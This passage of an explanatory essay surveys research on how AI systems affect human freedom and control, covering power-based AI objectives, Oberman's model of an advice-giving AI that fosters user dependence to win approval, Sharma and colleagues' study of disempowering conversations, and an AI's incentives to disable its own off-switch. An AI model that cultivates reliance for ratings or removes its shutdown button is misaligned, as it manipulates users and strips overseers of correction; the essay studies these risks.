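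Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reply that freedom depends on how probable interference is. Kramer imagines a gentle giant who could easily rule his neighbours but has no wish to, and lives apart from them in the hills. The neighbours can do everything they could do without him, so it is hard to see what freedom they have lost. On this view, a master's power matters because people who hold such power tend to use it.

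The matching formula averages over everything the car might do, weighted by probability. If the car refuses 1% of trips, the passenger's individual power is log₂(1 + 3 × 0.99²) = 1.98 bits, compared with 2 bits if it never refuses. But Carter and Kramer also count combinations of actions over time, and these are more sensitive to small risks. A passenger who needs treatment at the clinic every week for a year has only a 59% chance that the car will make all 52 trips.

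Pettit objects that if freedom depends on probability, a slave can become freer by flattering the master. Carter and Kramer answer that the slave has then lost the option of doing as they like without flattery. This loss can be measured in bits. A passenger who can be at any of four places, including home, whether or not they flatter the operator, has eight combinations, or 3 bits. If the car leaves home only for flatterers, five combinations remain, or 2.32 bits. So a measure based on expected behaviour can capture this kind of dependence if its list of goals includes going to the clinic without having to flatter anyone.

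Both formulas cause problems as objectives for an AI. Guaranteed power excludes help that the AI could withdraw, so an AI that maximised it would have no reason to drive anyone anywhere, but would have a reason to hand over the keys or bind itself to obey. Heitzig and Potham's AI also binds itself, but only to make its behaviour predictable. If a passenger already knows that the car obeys, a binding promise raises guaranteed power from 0 bits to 2 but leaves expected power unchanged. Once an AI can overpower everybody, everyone's guaranteed power is 0 whether the AI cures diseases or does nothing, and only a limit on the AI's abilities can raise it.

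The probability formula needs an estimate of how likely the AI is to turn against people. Heitzig and Potham's AI computes individual power using its own policy, so an AI whose policy is to keep helping people sets this probability to zero. That estimate is unreliable if the AI is wrong about its own future behavior or if someone changes its software.

### Control over the AI and control over one's life

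The table shows that a passenger can have guaranteed power without any control over the car. In the third row, they can get to the clinic whatever the operator does, because they can walk. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) develops this point into a general argument. The paper observes that people who write about losing control to AI usually mean losing control of the AI itself, and rarely explain what control is. It defines control as the ability to set attainable goals "that are not a foregone conclusion", and to achieve them reliably.

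Under this definition, people can lack control over an AI and still have control over what they care about, such as a supply of food. They can also control an AI but lack control over what they care about. For example, a car that follows every instruction does little for a passenger if the clinic has closed. An AI could therefore reduce people's control just by disrupting things, without gaining any control itself.

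Chin and colleagues list four requirements for being in control:

- The person can set goals, and change them later.
- They have a working loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and acting.
- They have enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way.
- The goals of the subsystems they rely on fit their own.

Control also comes in levels. A passenger who no longer chooses the route has lost control of the driving, but may still choose the destination and reach it.

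This usefully corrects the idea that safety depends on commanding every AI. It also excludes the car that drives a fixed round of all four places, since that car will reach the clinic whatever anyone asks. But the word "reliably" reopens the dispute between Pettit and his critics. A car that has carried out a thousand requests has a reliable record, but its operator can still stop it tomorrow. Separating control of the AI from control of one's life works best where people can get what they need without the AI.

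### An adviser that can only talk

In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, Adam Oberman of McGill University argues that people can overrule an AI that only gives advice by ignoring it in a single exchange, but can lose this ability over a long relationship. He gives the example of someone who asks an assistant for driving directions. The directions are usually right, so the person stops checking them. A year later, they follow every turn and couldn't work out the route alone. Their goals haven't changed, but they have lost the habit of overruling the assistant.

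His model describes this habit with one number, ε, the share of the person's behaviour that follows the advice. With probability ε the person does what the message recommends, and otherwise they do what they would have done anyway. Each message then changes ε:

next ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

Here η is how strongly the message builds reliance, for example by flattering the person, and δ is how fast reliance fades with disuse. The factor 1 − ε makes reliance grow more slowly as it approaches 1. If every message has η = 0.1 and nothing fades, reliance goes from 0 to 0.10, then 0.19, then 0.27. If δ is 0.05 instead, reliance levels off at two thirds. A message can build reliance while recommending what the person would have done anyway, so a check on whether individual messages change people's behaviour would miss this effect.

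Oberman defines the person's power by what they can guarantee:

W(u) = max over the person's policies, min over the adviser's messages, of the discounted value under u

Here u is any way of scoring outcomes, and the person's power is the whole collection of W(u), one for each u. Nobody has to list or weigh goals, but the measure often doesn't determine which of two people has more power. A rich person who can't leave the house can guarantee some things that a poor person who travels freely can't, and vice versa. The calculation also holds ε at its present level. Oberman calls taking the minimum over messages a normative commitment and attributes it to Pettit.

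He proves that more reliance never raises any of these guarantees, as long as the adviser can recommend anything the person could do unaided. An adviser with more influence can imitate one with less by using the extra influence to recommend what the person was about to do. It can therefore do any harm the less influential adviser could, and possibly more.

If each step is worth between 0 and 1, the loss is at most ε/(1 − γ)², which can be large over long periods. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, the bound allows a loss of 5 out of a possible 10, because a few bad early steps can reduce the value of every later step.

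### How kindness hides the loss

To measure how much a person has lost since the adviser arrived, Oberman switches to a single u, the person's original one, and adds up three terms:

loss = displacement + lost guarantee − credit for benevolence

Displacement is how much less the person could now achieve alone because the world has changed, for example because they missed an operation that can't be rescheduled. The lost guarantee is the gap between what they could now achieve alone and what they can still guarantee with the adviser present. The credit is how much better off the adviser's actual messages leave them than the worst messages would.

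His smallest example fits a driver who chooses each day between physiotherapy at the clinic, worth 1, and an afternoon at the coast, worth 0. Without advice, the driver would always go to the clinic. Suppose reliance has reached 0.4.

| Adviser | Guaranteed value per day | Actual value per day | Lost guarantee | Credit | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always recommends the clinic | 0.6 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
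| Always recommends the coast | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |

The kind adviser has a loss of 0, and the loss would still be 0 if reliance reached 0.9 and the guarantee fell to 0.1. But Oberman writes that "kindness does not restore the guarantee." If someone bought the company at that point and changed the recommendations, the loss would jump to 0.9, even though the driver's reliance had not changed.

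The total does not reflect this, because the guarantee is subtracted in the second term and added in the credit, and therefore cancels out. The total equals the value the person could originally have had alone, minus the value they get now. This is a reasonable measure of harm done so far, but anyone monitoring an assistant for dependence would have to track the lost guarantee separately.

### Fifteen rounds or sixteen

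Oberman gives the adviser its first reason to build reliance by rewarding it for approval and assuming that people who rely on an adviser second-guess it less and so rate the same answer higher. In each round the adviser can answer as helpfully as possible, or send a slightly less useful message that builds dependence. The second choice lowers approval now but raises it a little in every later round.

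In his numerical example, a dependence-building message costs 0.1 in approval and raises reliance by 0.01 from a start of zero. Each later round then earns an extra 0.01, discounted by 0.95 per round. The formula gives these totals:

| Length of the relationship | Cost of the message | Discounted gain |
|---|---|---|
| 15 rounds | 0.100 | 0.097 |
| 16 rounds | 0.100 | 0.102 |
| No end | 0.100 | 0.190 |

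So the best strategy in a 15-round session is to answer helpfully throughout, but in a 16-round session it is to begin by building dependence, even though the model and the reward are the same. This supports Oberman's claim that safety tests should cover the conditions of use as well as the AI.

The adviser's incentive jumps, but the harm does not. In 16 rounds, only one such message is worth sending for the adviser, and reliance reaches 1%. If the relationship never ends, the formulas give 64 such messages in a row, after which the person follows the advice 47% of the time. An adviser that values the future more, with a discount factor of 0.99, stops only when reliance is about 90%.

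These results bear on several popular safeguards:

- **A check before release.** Testers might certify that people currently ignore the adviser and then require each message to have no more influence than present reliance allows. Every message meets that requirement automatically, even while reliance is climbing.
- **A cap on reliance**, set from outside so that the conversation can't raise it. This limits the lost guarantee but doesn't undo what has already happened. If the cap is 5%, and every day the adviser recommends something irreversible that the person would never do unprompted, the chance that it has happened within 50 days is 92%.
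- **Short sessions with a reset.** These remove the incentive to build reliance, but the proof assumes that reliance starts at zero each time. Erasing the assistant's memory may do little to the habits of a person who comes back every day.

The model assumes that a person either follows the advice or does what they had planned, and can't use the advice to make a better plan, for example by inferring from a suggested turn that there is traffic ahead. Oberman shows that someone who can do this has at least as much guaranteed power, so the model overstates their loss. Whether their guarantees still fall steadily as reliance grows is an open question. The model also uses one number for all kinds of trust, though people may follow an assistant's directions and ignore its medical advice.

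The model also assumes that the person's unaided ability never changes, so it undercounts what the driver who forgets the roads has lost. A reset wouldn't bring that knowledge back.

The largest omission is any change in what the person wants. An adviser could persuade the driver that the coast is better than physiotherapy, and the driver would then go there willingly. Oberman leaves this to future work. The effect of reliance on approval is also an assumption, and the numbers in the example are invented, so 15 rounds is no guide to how long real sessions should be.

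### What happens in real conversations

Some evidence comes from Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, who studied 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, the assistant made by Anthropic, from one week in December 2025. The lead researcher and McCain work at Anthropic. They consider a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that:

1. their beliefs about reality are inaccurate;
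2. their value judgements are not authentically theirs;
3. their actions are out of line with their values.

The researchers illustrate this with someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince them that the forest is scrubland, press them into ranking the economy above nature when they don't really agree, or draft a public comment for them that misstates their position. In the last case they could still have written their own comment, but the researchers count them as disempowered because the definition concerns what happens, not what the person is able to do.

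Someone can lose guaranteed power without being disempowered in Sharma and colleagues' sense, as when a driver follows an assistant's directions to exactly the places they want to go. Sharma and colleagues say that losing the ability to navigate by the stars while gaining satellite navigation isn't disempowering. Their study therefore can't show whether people's guarantees are shrinking, though it includes the changes in values that Oberman's model omits.

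A transcript rarely reveals a person's real values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. Language models filtered out irrelevant conversations and then rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. The ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, which is a lenient test on a four-level scale.

| Finding | Share of conversations |
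|---|---|
| Severe potential for distorted beliefs | 0.076%, about 1 in 1,300 |
| Severe potential for distorted value judgements | between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 |
| Severe potential for distorted actions | between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 |
| Signs that someone had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs that someone had acted against their values | 0.018% |

Severe cases were rare. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software, which made up roughly 40% of all use. In some conversations, people asked for word-for-word romantic messages over 50 to 100 exchanges or more and seemed to send them as written. Some later regretted it, with comments like "it wasn't me".

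The reported rates of actual harm are probably too low, because the researchers saw each conversation in isolation. Someone who sends a message and regrets it days later may never tell the assistant. For the same reason, the researchers couldn't see reliance growing slowly across many conversations. They found that conversations with clearer signs of dependence also had more potential for disempowerment, but this is a correlation, and vulnerable people may be more likely both to become dependent and to have such conversations.

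### What people's ratings reward

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 exchanges that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Exchanges with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, of any of the three kinds, received a larger share of thumbs up than average.

The result was different when the transcript showed actual harm. People who had adopted false beliefs still gave higher ratings than average, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false. People who had acted against their values or accepted a value judgement that wasn't theirs gave ratings well below average, partly because researchers identified these cases by signs of regret. So ratings may help detect harm only when people notice it.

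This fits Oberman's assumption that reliance raises approval but doesn't establish it. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a response that left the decision to them. The people who choose to rate conversations may also be unusual. Moderate and severe potential became more common in the rated exchanges over the year, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The researchers couldn't tell whether the cause was new models, different users or people becoming more open about their problems.

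In a second test, Sharma and colleagues examined a standard preference model. Developers often train assistants with such models, which learn from human judgements to predict which responses people will prefer. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering responses, generated 32 responses to each, and had the model choose the best. The chosen responses were disempowering about as often as the full set. This suggests that such training would neither strongly encourage an assistant to foster dependence nor stop it from doing so. The result is less alarming than the thumbs data, but the prompts were artificial and the test covered only single responses, whereas Oberman's adviser profits only over many rounds.

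### Planning for the AI's own failure

Oberman analyses an adviser that pursues approval. Heitzig and Potham's AI pursues human power instead, but it might still make people depend on it. In an appendix to *A Fair Objective*, they propose that the AI plan as if it might stop working or turn hostile.

To guard against failure, the designer adds a small chance at each step that the AI stops acting, temporarily or for good. Suppose an AI decides whether a town spends its money on the driverless car or on a bus line. If the car gets the money, it serves all four places, but the passenger is stuck at home if it fails. If the bus line gets the money, the car serves only three places, including home, but the bus can replace it if it fails.

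In their formula, with ξ = η = 1, each step adds a penalty of one divided by the number of attainable goals, and the AI minimises the discounted total. The calculation below for this invented town assumes γᵣ = 0.99 and a permanent failure.

| Assumed chance of failure per step | Total cost without the bus | Total cost with the bus |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 33.3 |
| 0.13% | about 33.5 | 33.3 |
| 1% | 62.3 | 33.3 |

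The AI closes the bus line if it assumes it will never fail, but keeps it if it assumes a failure rate above about 0.13%. Heitzig and Potham recommend assuming a rate above 1 − γᵣ, which is 1% here. This is well above the threshold, so their AI would keep the bus line.

A hostile AI is a different risk, since it might use its abilities against the passenger. To account for this, the designer assumes a small chance that the AI will become permanently corrupted and then try to minimise human power. This assumption could change how the AI treats its own off-switch. In the earlier example, where a person could attain 100 goals with the AI and 90 without it, the AI usually disabled the button that would destroy it.

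Suppose that the person presses this button by mistake in 1% of steps, and that a corrupted AI would leave them with a single goal. Suppose also that the AI must either remove the button now or put it permanently beyond its own reach, and that the person would press it as soon as the AI became corrupted. Leaving aside the small value of the button as an extra goal, the AI removes the button if it assumes it can't be corrupted, and keeps it if it assumes a chance of corruption above about six in a million per step. Even a small chance of corruption justifies keeping the button despite many accidental presses, because a loyal AI's help is worth ten goals and a corrupted AI takes away ninety-nine.

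That calculation scores the hostile period the same way as any other. The rule in the appendix does not, and taken literally it seems to go wrong. It has the AI compute a long-term score for the hostile period with human power counted as negative, and then reverse the sign of the score. With γᵣ = 0.99 and the same ξ and η, a person who keeps b bits forever ordinarily has a long-term score of b − 6.64, where 6.64 is log₂ 100 and comes from adding up the steps. Counting power as negative gives −b − 6.64, and reversing the sign gives b + 6.64. A person with 0 bits under a hostile AI therefore scores 6.64, while a person with 100 goals under a loyal one scores 0, so the AI would rate its own corruption as an improvement. Scoring the hostile period the same way as any other avoids the error.

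Even with that repair, the remedy belongs on Carter and Kramer's side of the dispute, because it averages over what the AI might do, using a deliberately pessimistic probability that the designer chooses. Its advantage over maximising guaranteed power is that it penalises dependence while still giving some weight to help that the AI could withdraw. For an adviser, it would be a reason to keep reliance low, because a corrupted adviser could do more harm the larger the share of people who follow it.

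Heitzig and Potham haven't tested either version, and their protection against corruption works only when ρ, which sets the AI's attitude to risk, is 1. It also covers only the failures that the AI's model includes. If a corrupted car can at worst stay parked in that model, the AI will keep the bus line running but see no need for doors that open from the inside.
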